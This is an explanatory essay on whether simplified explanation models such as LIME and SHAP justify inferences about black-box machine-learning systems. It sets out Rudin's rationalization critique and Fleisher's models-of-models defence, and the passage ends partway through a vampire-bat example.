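# Can explanation models that differ from the original system justify inferences about it? Fidelity, similar algorithms and the models-of-models view

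## What is an explanation model, and what do people infer from it?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of computer science that tries to help people understand the decisions of machine-learning systems. Many of its methods build a second, much simpler model that gives similar answers to the original system, and people then draw conclusions about the system from the simple model. For example, if income has a large weight in a short equation that imitates a bank's loan software, the bank might tell an applicant that it rejected her because her income was low. But the equation usually works quite differently from the software, and the two sometimes give different answers. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such conclusions can be justified, and the answer depends largely on which conclusions they mean.

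### Black boxes

A *black box* is a trained system whose workings people cannot follow. Sometimes this is only because the owner treats the code as a trade secret, or because the person affected lacks technical training. The harder case is a system that even its developers cannot follow, although they have full access to it.

Deep neural networks are the usual example. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them whenever the network makes a mistake on an example, until mistakes become rare. The developers know how a unit works, how the units connect and how the training ran, and they can print out every weight. But they usually have no account of what a given weight contributes to a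 given decision.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) points out that a person could read a model's code and check each coefficient and still find it very hard to understand one prediction, because the model has so many parameters in such a complicated arrangement. Today's general-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they also spread information across many neurons, which makes it difficult to isolate the part responsible for a particular behaviour. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

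Not knowing how a model makes its predictions can be dangerous. Garreau and von Luxburg retell the case of a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk, presumably because hospitals had treated them fastest and more of them had survived. A hospital that used these scores to decide who could wait would have made asthmatics wait. Testing the model's accuracy on past records would not reveal this problem. Someone has to find out that asthma lowers the score.

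### Replacing a black box and explaining one

One remedy is to replace the black box with an *inherently interpretable model*, one simple enough for people to understand directly, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or a linear equation with a handful of terms. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) favour interpretable models where developers can build them, but concede in *Justifiability and AI* that a simple model as accurate as the black box can be very hard to identify, particularly for images and text, and may not exist in some cases.

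*Post hoc explanation* means explaining a finished black-box system without changing it. It uses an *explanation model*, which Lundberg and Lee define as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". Many papers call this a surrogate model.

The two approaches are easy to confuse because a doctor may see the same sort of object in both, such as a decision tree with five branches. If the tree made the diagnosis, a doctor who reads it is reading the actual grounds of the decision. But if an engineer fitted the tree afterwards to the answers of a neural network that made the diagnosis, the tree took no part in the decision. Critics who call post hoc explanations rationalizations start from this difference.

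### One decision or the whole system

An explanation model may cover everything the original does or only a small region around one case. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez describes a *global* explanation model as a simpler model M, built so that M(x) ≈ f(x) across the range of inputs, where f is the original model. Typical examples are rule lists and small decision trees, used by people such as doctors and judges who want a general idea of what a system can do. *Local* explanation models are for people who want to know about a single decision, such as a loan refusal.

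The case for local explanation models is mostly geometrical, since a straight line can closely follow a curve near one point but not along its whole length. The drawback, as Babic and colleagues emphasize, is that each explanation applies to only one person. If a bank refuses both Steve and Stacey, the equation that fits the software's behaviour around Steve's application will generally have different coefficients from the one that fits around Stacey's. An input that is decisive for Steve may be unimportant for most applicants.

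Whether local or global, an explanation model has some degree of *fidelity*, which is how closely its outputs agree with the original's on a stated set of inputs. Fidelity measures agreement with the original, not with the world, so an explanation model that reproduced the pneumonia system's mistake about asthma would score well for doing so. The inputs must be stated because the same explanation model can agree perfectly with the original on one set and badly on another. Fidelity also compares only outputs, and two systems can agree on every answer but reach their answers by different steps. This is one reason a high score shows less about the original than it may seem to.

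### How LIME builds a local explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known local method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs no access to the inside of the original system, because it only sends inputs and collects answers.

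Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted old internet newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and got 94% of held-out posts right. To explain the label on one post, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Perturb the input. LIME makes thousands of variants of the post, each with a random selection of its words deleted. (For a photograph it greys out patches; for a row in a table it changes the entries.)
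2. Query the original. It runs the classifier on every variant and records the probability of "Atheism".
3. Weight the variants by closeness. A variant that keeps nearly all the words counts for a lot, and one that has lost most of them counts for little.
4. Fit a sparse linear model to these results. The model is a sum with one coefficient per word, and "sparse" means that all but a few coefficients are zero.
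5. Report the remaining coefficients. A positive one marks a word that pushed the probability up, a negative one a word that pushed it down.

For one post, the highest-ranked words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned to rely on text from message headers. On web pages about the two subjects, which lack such headers, its accuracy was 57.3%.

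In symbols, LIME's explanation of a case x is the model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

and the sum runs over all the perturbed variants.

- f is the original, and f(z) is its output for the variant z: here, the probability of "Atheism".
- g is a candidate explanation model from a family G that the user picks in advance. For linear models g(z′) = w · z′, where w is the list of coefficients.
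- z′ is a simplified description of a variant as a string of ones and zeros, one for each word still present and zero for each word deleted. z is the same variant in whatever form the original accepts.
- π_x(z) is the closeness of z to x. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off as variants get further away.
- L therefore measures *in*fidelity: the squared disagreement between g and f, added up with the nearby variants counting most.
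- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, for instance the number of non-zero coefficients. For text Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any model with more than K words, which amounts to a hard limit on length.

The two terms conflict. A longer equation would usually fit better, but nobody can take in an equation with a thousand terms, so Ω penalizes length. In practice, LIME approximates the solution by first selecting K features with Lasso, a standard statistical procedure, and then finding their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

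People choose how far the neighbourhood extends, how many features to report and which simplified vocabulary to use, and each choice can affect what the explanation shows. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches will never reveal this rule, because the sepia is in every patch. The width σ also matters. Garreau and von Luxburg found that changing the corresponding setting in the version of LIME for tables can turn a coefficient from negative to positive, even though the original model and the case stay the same.

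SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, also explains a prediction as a sum of contributions, but it calculates them with a rule from game theory. It considers the inputs in every possible order, records how much each one changes the expected prediction when it is added, and averages these changes. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi that would cost Alice 10 dollars alone, Bob 15 dollars alone, and the pair 20 dollars. Alice adds 10 dollars to the fare if she is counted first and 5 if she is counted second, so her share is the average, 7.50, and Bob's is 12.50. The shares add up to the full fare, just as SHAP's contributions and the average prediction add up to the original system's output.

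Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a simple model to the original around one point. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Conclusions about LIME's logic therefore apply to a large family of methods.

### A small example: explaining a multiplication

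Nobody knows the right answer for a real black box, so it helps to take an original system that everyone understands and treat it as a black box. Suppose the original multiplies two inputs, f = x1 · x2, and is given x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, so it outputs 6.

LIME's default setting for tables would complicate matters, because it first sorts each input into ranges and reports something like "x1 between 1.5 and 2.6". Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a version without the ranges, in which the perturbations are random noise around the case. They prove that with enough samples each coefficient equals the covariance of the output with that input, divided by the variance of the input. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together.)

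Call the random changes u and v, so that x1 = 2 + u and x2 = 3 + v. Then

f = (2 + u)(3 + v) = 6 + 3u + 2v + uv.

If the changes are symmetric around zero and independent of each other, the product uv averages out to zero and has no covariance with u or with v. It drops out of the fit. The coefficients are 3 and 2, and the explanation model is

g = 6 + 3(x1 − 2) + 2(x2 − 3).

The original and the fit differ by exactly the term that dropped out, (x1 − 2)(x2 − 3). Someone who has only g might draw three kinds of conclusions, and some hold up much better than others.

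An *inference about outputs* is a conclusion about what the original will output for a given input. At (2.1, 3.1) the fit gives 6.5 and the original 6.51, which is close enough for nearly any use. At (4, 6) the fit gives 18 and the original 24. But the error doesn't depend only on distance. At (10, 3) both give 30, because the difference vanishes whenever one of the inputs keeps its old value. A tester who varied the inputs one at a time would therefore find perfect agreement at any distance and miss the error that appears when both change together.

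We can see the size of the error here because we know the formula. For a real black box, we have to assume that it behaves smoothly between and beyond the points sampled by LIME. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that common local explanations do not inform the user about the original's function if we assume little or nothing about how simple or robust that function is.

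An *inference about dependence* is a conclusion about which inputs the original's answer depends on and how the answer would change if they changed. Near (2, 3) the fit gets this right. Both inputs matter, and raising x1 by 0.1 does raise the output by 0.3. The fit becomes inaccurate further away. Where x2 is 6, an extra unit of x1 adds 6 to the output instead of 3, and where x2 is 0 it adds nothing. Someone who wants to know what a modest change to this case would do can still rely on g.

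An *inference about process* is a conclusion about the inner steps by which the original reaches its answer. Here, such an inference from g fails even at (2, 3), where the outputs agree exactly. The original does not triple a change in one input, double a change in the other and add the results, as g does. It has no coefficient of 3. The 3 in front of x1 in g is the value of x2 at that point.

A better fit would not necessarily help, because different *algorithms* (step-by-step procedures) can compute the same *function* (mapping from inputs to outputs). A program could find the product of two numbers by multiplying them, looking the answer up in a stored table, or adding their logarithms and converting back. All three methods would return the same outputs for LIME's queries and so get the same coefficients. Páez accordingly holds that simple global explanation models carry no information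 about the original's algorithm, and Babic and colleagues similarly object that neither LIME nor SHAP reveals the original's internal architecture.

In ordinary talk, people don't separate these conclusions. "The system put a lot of weight on your income" could mean that a higher income would have changed the result, or that the system internally multiplies a number for income by a large weight. The bank's short equation might support the first claim quite well and not support the second at all. An applicant deciding whether to reapply after a pay rise needs only the first, provided the rise is not so large, or so mixed up with other changes, that the equation no longer fits her case.

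### Huskies, wolves and snow

The most famous use of LIME was to infer what a classifier's predictions depended on. To make a deliberately bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on features that Google's Inception image network extracted from these photographs. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

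They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow, which the classifier labelled a husky, and a husky in snow, which it labelled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which show only the patches that most influenced the label. For the misclassified husky, these were patches of snow.

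| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The sample is small, and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. Twelve students had suspected the snow without any help, though all of them had other guesses as well. Still, the conclusion that 25 students reached was correct, since the 60 further photographs had already shown, independently of LIME, that the label followed the background. The students could stop trusting the classifier without knowing how it combined its features to arrive at "wolf", which the highlighted patches did not show.

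## Why do critics call these explanations rationalizations?

A manager who rejects a job applicant out of prejudice and afterwards says the applicant lacked experience has rationalized his decision. The applicant may really have lacked experience, but that didn't affect the decision. Critics suspect that post hoc explanations have the same fault. The explanation model took no part in the original system's decision, so the reason people infer from it may not be why the system decided as it did.

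### Rudin's dilemma

In the best-known version of the charge, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation model matched the original perfectly, a court or a bank could use it instead of the black box. If the match is imperfect, the explanation model misrepresents the original for some inputs, and its users may not know which ones. For example, an explanation model that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box either.

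This dilemma is a stronger objection to global explanation models than to local ones, because a local model can have perfect fidelity in its own neighbourhood without making the original redundant. For example, a linear equation could match a bank's loan software perfectly for every application that resembles Steve's, and the bank would still need the software for all other applications.

Rudin also moves rather quickly from 10% disagreement to the claim that a tenth of the explanations are incorrect. An explanation is usually a claim about what an output depends on, and a model can be right about that while getting some outputs wrong. The linear fit to the multiplication was wrong about some distant inputs but right about the effect of small changes near (2, 3). A model can also get outputs right while being wrong about what they depend on, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

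### Right outputs, wrong reasons

Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. But in all the datasets she has worked with, age and criminal history correlate with race. An explanation model could therefore match the software's predictions fairly well, and so have high fidelity, using a rule that predicts arrest for black people. The explanation given to a defendant would then wrongly attribute the software's prediction to his race, which the software never used.

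Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race still made a difference in this model after ProPublica controlled for age and criminal history, and according to Rudin, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If the score follows a curve as people get older, a straight line will miss part of the effect of age, and that part can show up as an effect of anything correlated with age, such as race.

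The example shows that matching a system's outputs well doesn't justify an inference about which inputs the system depends on. It is less clear how far the example applies to methods like LIME. ProPublica had records of real people, among whom race, age and criminal history vary together. Someone with access to the software could change only a defendant's race (if the software accepts race as an input) and see whether the score changes. LIME makes changes of this kind, but ProPublica couldn't because COMPAS is a trade secret. Rudin believes that COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it.

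She suggests calling these approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. "The software tends to refuse people with low incomes" is a more modest claim than "the software refused you because of your income", and an explanation model fitted only to past records supports little more than the modest claim.

Some explanations instead leave out too much. *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the maps supporting the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, with both highlighting the dog. A user who sees only the map for the correct label might think it explains why the network got the answer right, even though nearly the same map supports an absurd answer.

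### "Ersatz understanding"

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, applied this criticism to medicine as lawmakers were moving towards requiring explanations of algorithmic decisions. They object that post hoc methods produce reasons that are "not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions" and may have no causal connection with them. A doctor who reads such an explanation learns little about how the system works but may believe she understands it better. They call this "ersatz understanding" and compare the supposed benefit to fool's gold.

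Critics add that the explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels of a scan may produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. They also worry that an investigator who relies on the explanation model after a mistake could be led away from the real cause, because she is studying an approximation of the function that made the decision.

There is decent evidence that people can feel they understand a system when they don't. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports an experiment in which placebo explanations, which contained no information about the recommendation, produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes tests in which Adebayo and colleagues applied popular saliency methods to a trained network and to an untrained one with random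 weights, and often got much the same maps. A doctor could find a map from the untrained network convincing even though that network had learned nothing.

Post hoc explanations may still give some real understanding. Hatherley and colleagues defend them by arguing that a doctor can have a functional understanding of a system without knowing its exact reasoning. They cite a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations made users better at predicting how a model's outputs would change when its inputs changed. If those predictions are correct, the users' understanding is real, but it is about how outputs depend on inputs, not the process that produces them. Babic, Gerke and colleagues complain mainly about that process, which they call the "inner workings", so the two sides could both be right.

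The complaint about process persists in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which warns that post hoc methods may produce "just-so stories" that happen to match a network's behaviour on some of its inputs. The paper contrasts these methods with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside the network.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues accept that researchers may build many different approximations of a black box to generate hypotheses, since the researchers will go on to test those hypotheses. The critics object to regulators requiring an explanation before a medical device can be sold.

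### The objection in premises

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher, who defends explanation models, rewrote the critics' complaint as a formal argument. He calls it the *rationalization objection*:

- **P1.** Explanation models do not compute the same function as the original.
- **P2.** Explanation models are imperfectly faithful, meaning that their outputs sometimes differ from the original's.
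- **P3.** If an explanation model has both of these features, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
- **Conclusion.** Explanation models do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher grants P1 because the difference is the reason for using an explanation model. LIME's equation adds up a few terms that anyone can read, and a deep network does nothing so simple. By "function" he seems to mean how a model works, since P1 would add little to P2 if the word meant only the mapping from inputs to outputs. He grants P2 for the same reason Rudin gives, which is that an interpretable model that copied the black box perfectly would be just as accurate, so nobody would need the black box.

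Only P3 connects the other two premises, which describe a pair of models, to the conclusion, which is about what people understand. Rudin's race example supports P3 in one case, but neither she nor Babic, Gerke and colleagues give a general argument that different workings and occasional disagreement usually prevent understanding. Fleisher rejects P3 because he thinks idealized models in science have both features and still provide understanding. Because P3 includes the word "probably", he needs more than a single exception to refute it.

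Fleisher's version of the argument has a more modest conclusion than the critics' own. Rudin says explanations must be wrong, and Babic, Gerke and colleagues say the understanding is fake. In Fleisher's version, the conclusion is only that the understanding is too slight to serve the purposes people have for it. He chose this version because its premises are easier to defend and its conclusion would still be damaging to the methods.

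The critics also complained that explanations mislead people, but Fleisher's rewritten version of their argument leaves this out. An explanation might give a doctor some real understanding of a system and also convince her that she understands far more than she does. Refuting P3 would not answer that complaint.

### Steve, Stacey and the tangent

In 2026, Babic and colleagues restated the charge in *Justifiability and AI*, using Steve and Stacey, the two refused loan applicants whose equations have different coefficients. Steve's equation also yields a refusal for him, but like a tangent to a curve, it fits only near his own case. Babic and colleagues take this to show that the equation merely rationalizes his refusal.

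It is hard to see why different coefficients would show that. The fit to the multiplication had coefficients 3 and 2 near (2, 3), and would have 1 and 5 near (5, 1). Both fits correctly describe how the product responds to small changes near those points. A method that reported the same coefficients at both points would be wrong at one of them or both. If the bank's software is nonlinear, correct accounts of what matters for Steve and for Stacey should generally differ. The argument shows that the explanations are local.

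LIME fits its equation to the software's answers on thousands of variants of Steve's application. The criticism would be stronger if the equation only had to refuse Steve. Countless equations do that, including one that refuses everyone whose name begins with S, and picking one of them would be a rationalization in the ordinary sense. But a good fit to the variants matches the slope of the software's output near Steve's application as well as its value there, as a tangent does for a curve. Steve needs that slope to know how a slightly higher income would affect his chances.

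Steve can't learn from his equation whether the bank held Stacey to the same standard, which he might reasonably want to know. Because many different curves share a tangent, very different software could have produced the same coefficients. If he treated those coefficients as the bank's lending policy, he would be rationalizing on the bank's behalf.

Babic and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between *motivating* reasons, which move an agent to act, and *normative* reasons, which justify the act. They argue that an explanation should give motivating reasons, that post hoc methods deliver normative ones at most, and that people should therefore ask instead whether a decision is justifiable. The classifier of wolves and huskies fits this view poorly, because LIME highlighted the snow, which did influence the label but would not justify calling an animal a wolf.

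### Using interpretable models instead

Rudin's remedy is to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models. One of her examples comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules. To predict whether someone will be arrested within two years, it produced this model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
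2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that, because COMPAS is so long, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake if people get 1% of the entries wrong.

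Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of missed payments. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead, which won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on FICO's data. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more from being able to read its models, which helped it find and correct errors in the data.

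Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. Because any dataset is finite, many quite different models may fit it about equally well. The set of all models nearly as accurate as the best one is called the *Rashomon set*, and the larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular problem has an accurate simple model, and Rudin admits that such models may be hard to find.

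The case is weaker for images. Grote distinguishes *strong* interpretability, as in regression equations and decision trees, from *moderate* interpretability, which usually means a neural network with some interpretable parts. He doubts that a decision tree could replace deep learning on clinical tasks where deep learning performs extremely well. Moderately interpretable models do better. BagNets, which classify a picture by combining evidence from small patches, came close to the best deep networks of the time on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test.

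Another moderate model classifies breast lesions by comparing them with prototypes, which it learned partly from radiologists' annotations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the radiologists scored 0.91 and the model scored about 0.07 lower. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained deep network would have compared, so we can't tell how much interpretability reduced performance. He still prefers interpretable models for medicine because he values stable performance across hospitals more than high benchmark scores, but he treats the trade-off as an empirical question that results from new models could settle either way.

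Rudin, who had worked on criminal justice, health care, energy and credit, wrote in 2018 that she had not yet met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Her claim is much harder to defend for general-purpose models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can do the same work. According to Babic and colleagues, one sign that a simple substitute exists is that a small number of quantities can capture most of what matters in the data. Rudin's argument remains influential in such cases. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) repeats it as a reason to prefer interpretable models in high-stakes fields.

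Computational difficulty doesn't decide between post-hoc explanations and interpretable models. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports proofs that finding explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is intractable for most non-trivial models, except in highly restricted cases. But finding the best interpretable model is also intractable in general, as Rudin acknowledges. These results concern the worst case, so they don't establish how hard a given problem will be in practice. CORELS, for example, found the best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

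The critics propose different remedies. Rudin proposes that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't cover cases where the black box is better. Babic, Gerke and colleagues think the right choice in those cases depends on the decision. To detect more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat, they would accept an unexplained black-box network if it is more accurate, and they want regulators to rely more on clinical trials. To decide which kidney patients get a scarce dialysis machine, they would give up some accuracy to have rules that everyone can inspect in advance.

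### Interpretable models simplify too

Defenders of post hoc explanation reply that interpretable models are simplifications too, though of the world rather than of another model. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, distinguishes how a machine-learning model idealizes the world from how an explanation idealizes that model. The CORELS list, for example, treats all 19-year-old men alike and ignores nearly everything about their lives. Rudin herself says that nobody should assume such predictive models represent how outcomes come about. If simplification alone made a model worthless, her preferred models would be worthless as accounts of crime. Sullivan concludes that falsehood itself is not the problem, but she argues that the leading post hoc methods often distort the wrong things.

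This is a good reply to the claim that explanations are useless because they "must be wrong", but it doesn't make the two approaches equally good. A defendant who asks why the software flagged him gets a complete and true answer from the rule list, but only an approximation from a black box with an explanation model, and that approximation may be inaccurate in his case.

An interpretable model, such as a rule list that predicts rearrest, needs no separate explanation, so researchers don't have to check an explanation against the model. This advantage disappears if a defendant asks why people like him get arrested again, because the rule list could predict arrests very well and still be no guide to what causes them. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that researchers can check a model's predictions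 against what happens in the world, and an explanation against the model, without ever checking whether the model works as the world does.

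## How does the models-of-models view answer the critics?

A bank's loan software is a model, because its developers trained it to represent how income, debt and other features of applicants relate to the chance of repayment. LIME's equation represents the software, so the equation is a model of a model. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, answers the rationalization objection by comparing explanation models with scientific ones. Physicists and biologists often use models that work quite differently from the things they represent and sometimes give wrong predictions, yet people learn a lot from these models. If explanation models misrepresent black boxes in the same way, then their different workings and imperfect fidelity are no reason to expect little understanding from them, and P3 is false.

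Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter noticed the same similarity in 2019 and took it as a reason to doubt most explanation methods. So Fleisher has to show how a false model can provide understanding, and then that an explanation model can provide it in the same way.

### What it takes to understand a decision

Fleisher is concerned with understanding *why* something is the case, for example why the bank refused Steve. His account has two parts:

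- A person understands why P if she grasps an explanation of P. An explanation of P consists of information about causal patterns relevant to why P is the case.
- She grasps the explanation if she accepts it and has the ability to use the information about causal patterns that it contains.

He takes most of this from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, though his emphasis on ability also draws partly on Alison Hills and Catherine Elgin. For Hills, someone who grasps why P can follow an explanation, give one herself and work out explanations for similar cases. Suppose LIME's equation attributes Steve's refusal mainly to his income. Steve doesn't grasp the explanation if he can only repeat it, but he does if he can work out that a modest rise in income would improve his chances, that a new phone number wouldn't, and that a similar applicant with a higher salary would probably have done better.

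This account separates understanding from the feeling of understanding. Fleisher would agree with the critics that placebo explanations give no understanding, even when people trust them, because they contain no usable information.

Understanding also comes in degrees. Someone who knows only that heat and drought make wildfires more frequent understands wildfires less well than a climate scientist, but still understands something about them. Students who learn Newton's mechanics come to understand why objects fall, even though Newton's theory is strictly false. An explanation model can therefore be useful to Steve even if it doesn't cover everything about the software.

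Fleisher offers his account only as a sufficient condition for understanding. Anyone who meets it understands why P, but there may be other ways to understand. A sufficient condition is all he needs, because he wants to show that some users of explanation models understand. To prove that none do, a critic would need a necessary condition that all of them fail to meet. The critic could also deny that Fleisher's condition is sufficient. She might hold that understanding a decision requires knowing the steps that led to it, and his definition would not force her to change her mind. He can reply that her standard would also rule out most of what people call understanding in science.

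### Causal patterns and interventions

Barometers usually fall before a storm, but nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Potochnik and Fleisher explain the difference with James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Woodward calls a change of the right kind an *intervention*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, he gives four conditions that a process I must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y:

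1. I alone sets the value of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill, whatever the pill contained.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. An experimenter breaks this condition if she watches the atmospheric pressure and pushes the needle down whenever it drops.
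4. I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The causal effect of X on Y is the difference that an intervention makes. If B stands for the other causes of Y, the effect of moving X from x′ to x is

Y(do(X = x), B) − Y(do(X = x′), B),

where "do" marks a value that an intervention has set, as opposed to one that somebody has merely observed. B appears in the formula because the same change can have different effects in different circumstances, as it did in the multiplication example.

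In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik uses the term *causal pattern* for a regularity of this kind that holds over a limited range of circumstances and may have exceptions. She says that grasping a pattern includes knowing its scope, the conditions under which it holds. Fleisher's definition doesn't mention scope, but Steve would need to know it. If he assumes the equation holds for any income, he may expect far too much from a large rise in income.

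LIME's queries are close to interventions, because LIME changes the entries in Steve's application at random, independently of anything else that affects the software's answer. An engineer who studies a black box has an advantage over most scientists here, because she can easily intervene on its inputs thousands of times. But she learns only how the software responds to the income entry on a form. If Steve finds a better job, other entries on his form may change as well.

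### A false model of a gas

Fleisher's first scientific example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. It relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its temperature T, where n is the amount of gas in moles and R is a constant. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, go through a standard derivation, which shows where a false assumption comes in:

1. Start with the partition function Z. This is a sum over all the possible states of the gas, with each state contributing e^(−E/kT), where E is its energy and k is Boltzmann's constant.
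2. Assume that the N molecules do not interact. Each molecule then has the whole volume available to it, whatever the others do, so Z = V^N · f(T)^N for some function f of the temperature.
3. Calculate the pressure, which is kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with volume. Since ln Z = N ln V + N ln f(T), that rate is N/V, and P = NkT/V. This is the ideal gas law, because Nk = nR.

The assumption in step 2 is false for every real gas. Real molecules take up space and attract one another. Elgin describes the perfectly elastic, non-attracting spheres of the model and comments, "There are no such molecules". Without the assumption, the same starting point leads to the virial equation:

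PV/(NkT) = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

Here the coefficient B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions among triplets, and so on. These extra terms matter when the gas is dense, but when it is thin, V is large and they nearly vanish, so the ideal gas law is almost right.

The van der Waals equation corrects the ideal gas law more simply. For one mole it is P = RT/(V − b) − a/V², where b accounts for the size of the molecules and a for their attraction. The table compares the two equations for one mole of carbon dioxide at 273 K (0 °C).

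| | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at 22.4 litres | 1.000 atm | 0.995 atm |
| Pressure at 1 litre | 22.4 atm | 19.8 atm |
| Rise in pressure at 1 litre if the gas warms by 10 K | 0.82 atm | 0.86 atm |

At 22.4 litres the two agree to about 0.5%. At 1 litre the ideal gas law gives a pressure 13% higher than the van der Waals equation. (The van der Waals equation is itself idealized, so this compares a simple model with a better model and not with a real gas.)

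The last row matters most for the comparison with explanation models. Even at 1 litre, where the ideal gas law is well off about the pressure, it is only about 4% off about how much the pressure rises when a sealed container is heated. At that volume, the law supports a fairly good inference about dependence and a rather poor one about outputs. An inference about process would be wrong at any volume, because real molecules always interact. The law therefore works differently from its target and gives some different outputs. P3 treats both features as a bar to understanding, but a student who learns the law can say what will happen to a sealed can when it is heated, and why.

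Philosophers disagree about whether the false assumption itself deserves any credit for this. Sullivan and Khalifa think it is merely convenient, because it makes the calculation easier and draws attention to what matters. They think a patient physicist could learn everything from the virial equation that can be learned from the ideal gas law. Potochnik disagrees in *Abandoning Veritism*, pointing out that scientists keep using the ideal gas law when more accurate equations are available. She thinks they do so because the extra detail would obscure the pattern they want to see.

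Fleisher doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that idealized models help people understand and that a model has to be accurate in some respect. As Potochnik puts it, an idealized model should be approximately true, although its assumptions need not be. By that standard, LIME may treat a nonlinear network as linear, provided that the resulting equation approximately describes how the network's outputs respond to small changes in the case being explained.

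### A game between vampire bats

Fleisher's second example, which he takes from Potochnik, is further from the truth. Vampire bats need to feed every night. When a bat fails to find food, others often feed it by regurgitating some of the blood they have drunk. This is puzzling, since natural selection would seem to favour a bat that accepts blood and never gives any.

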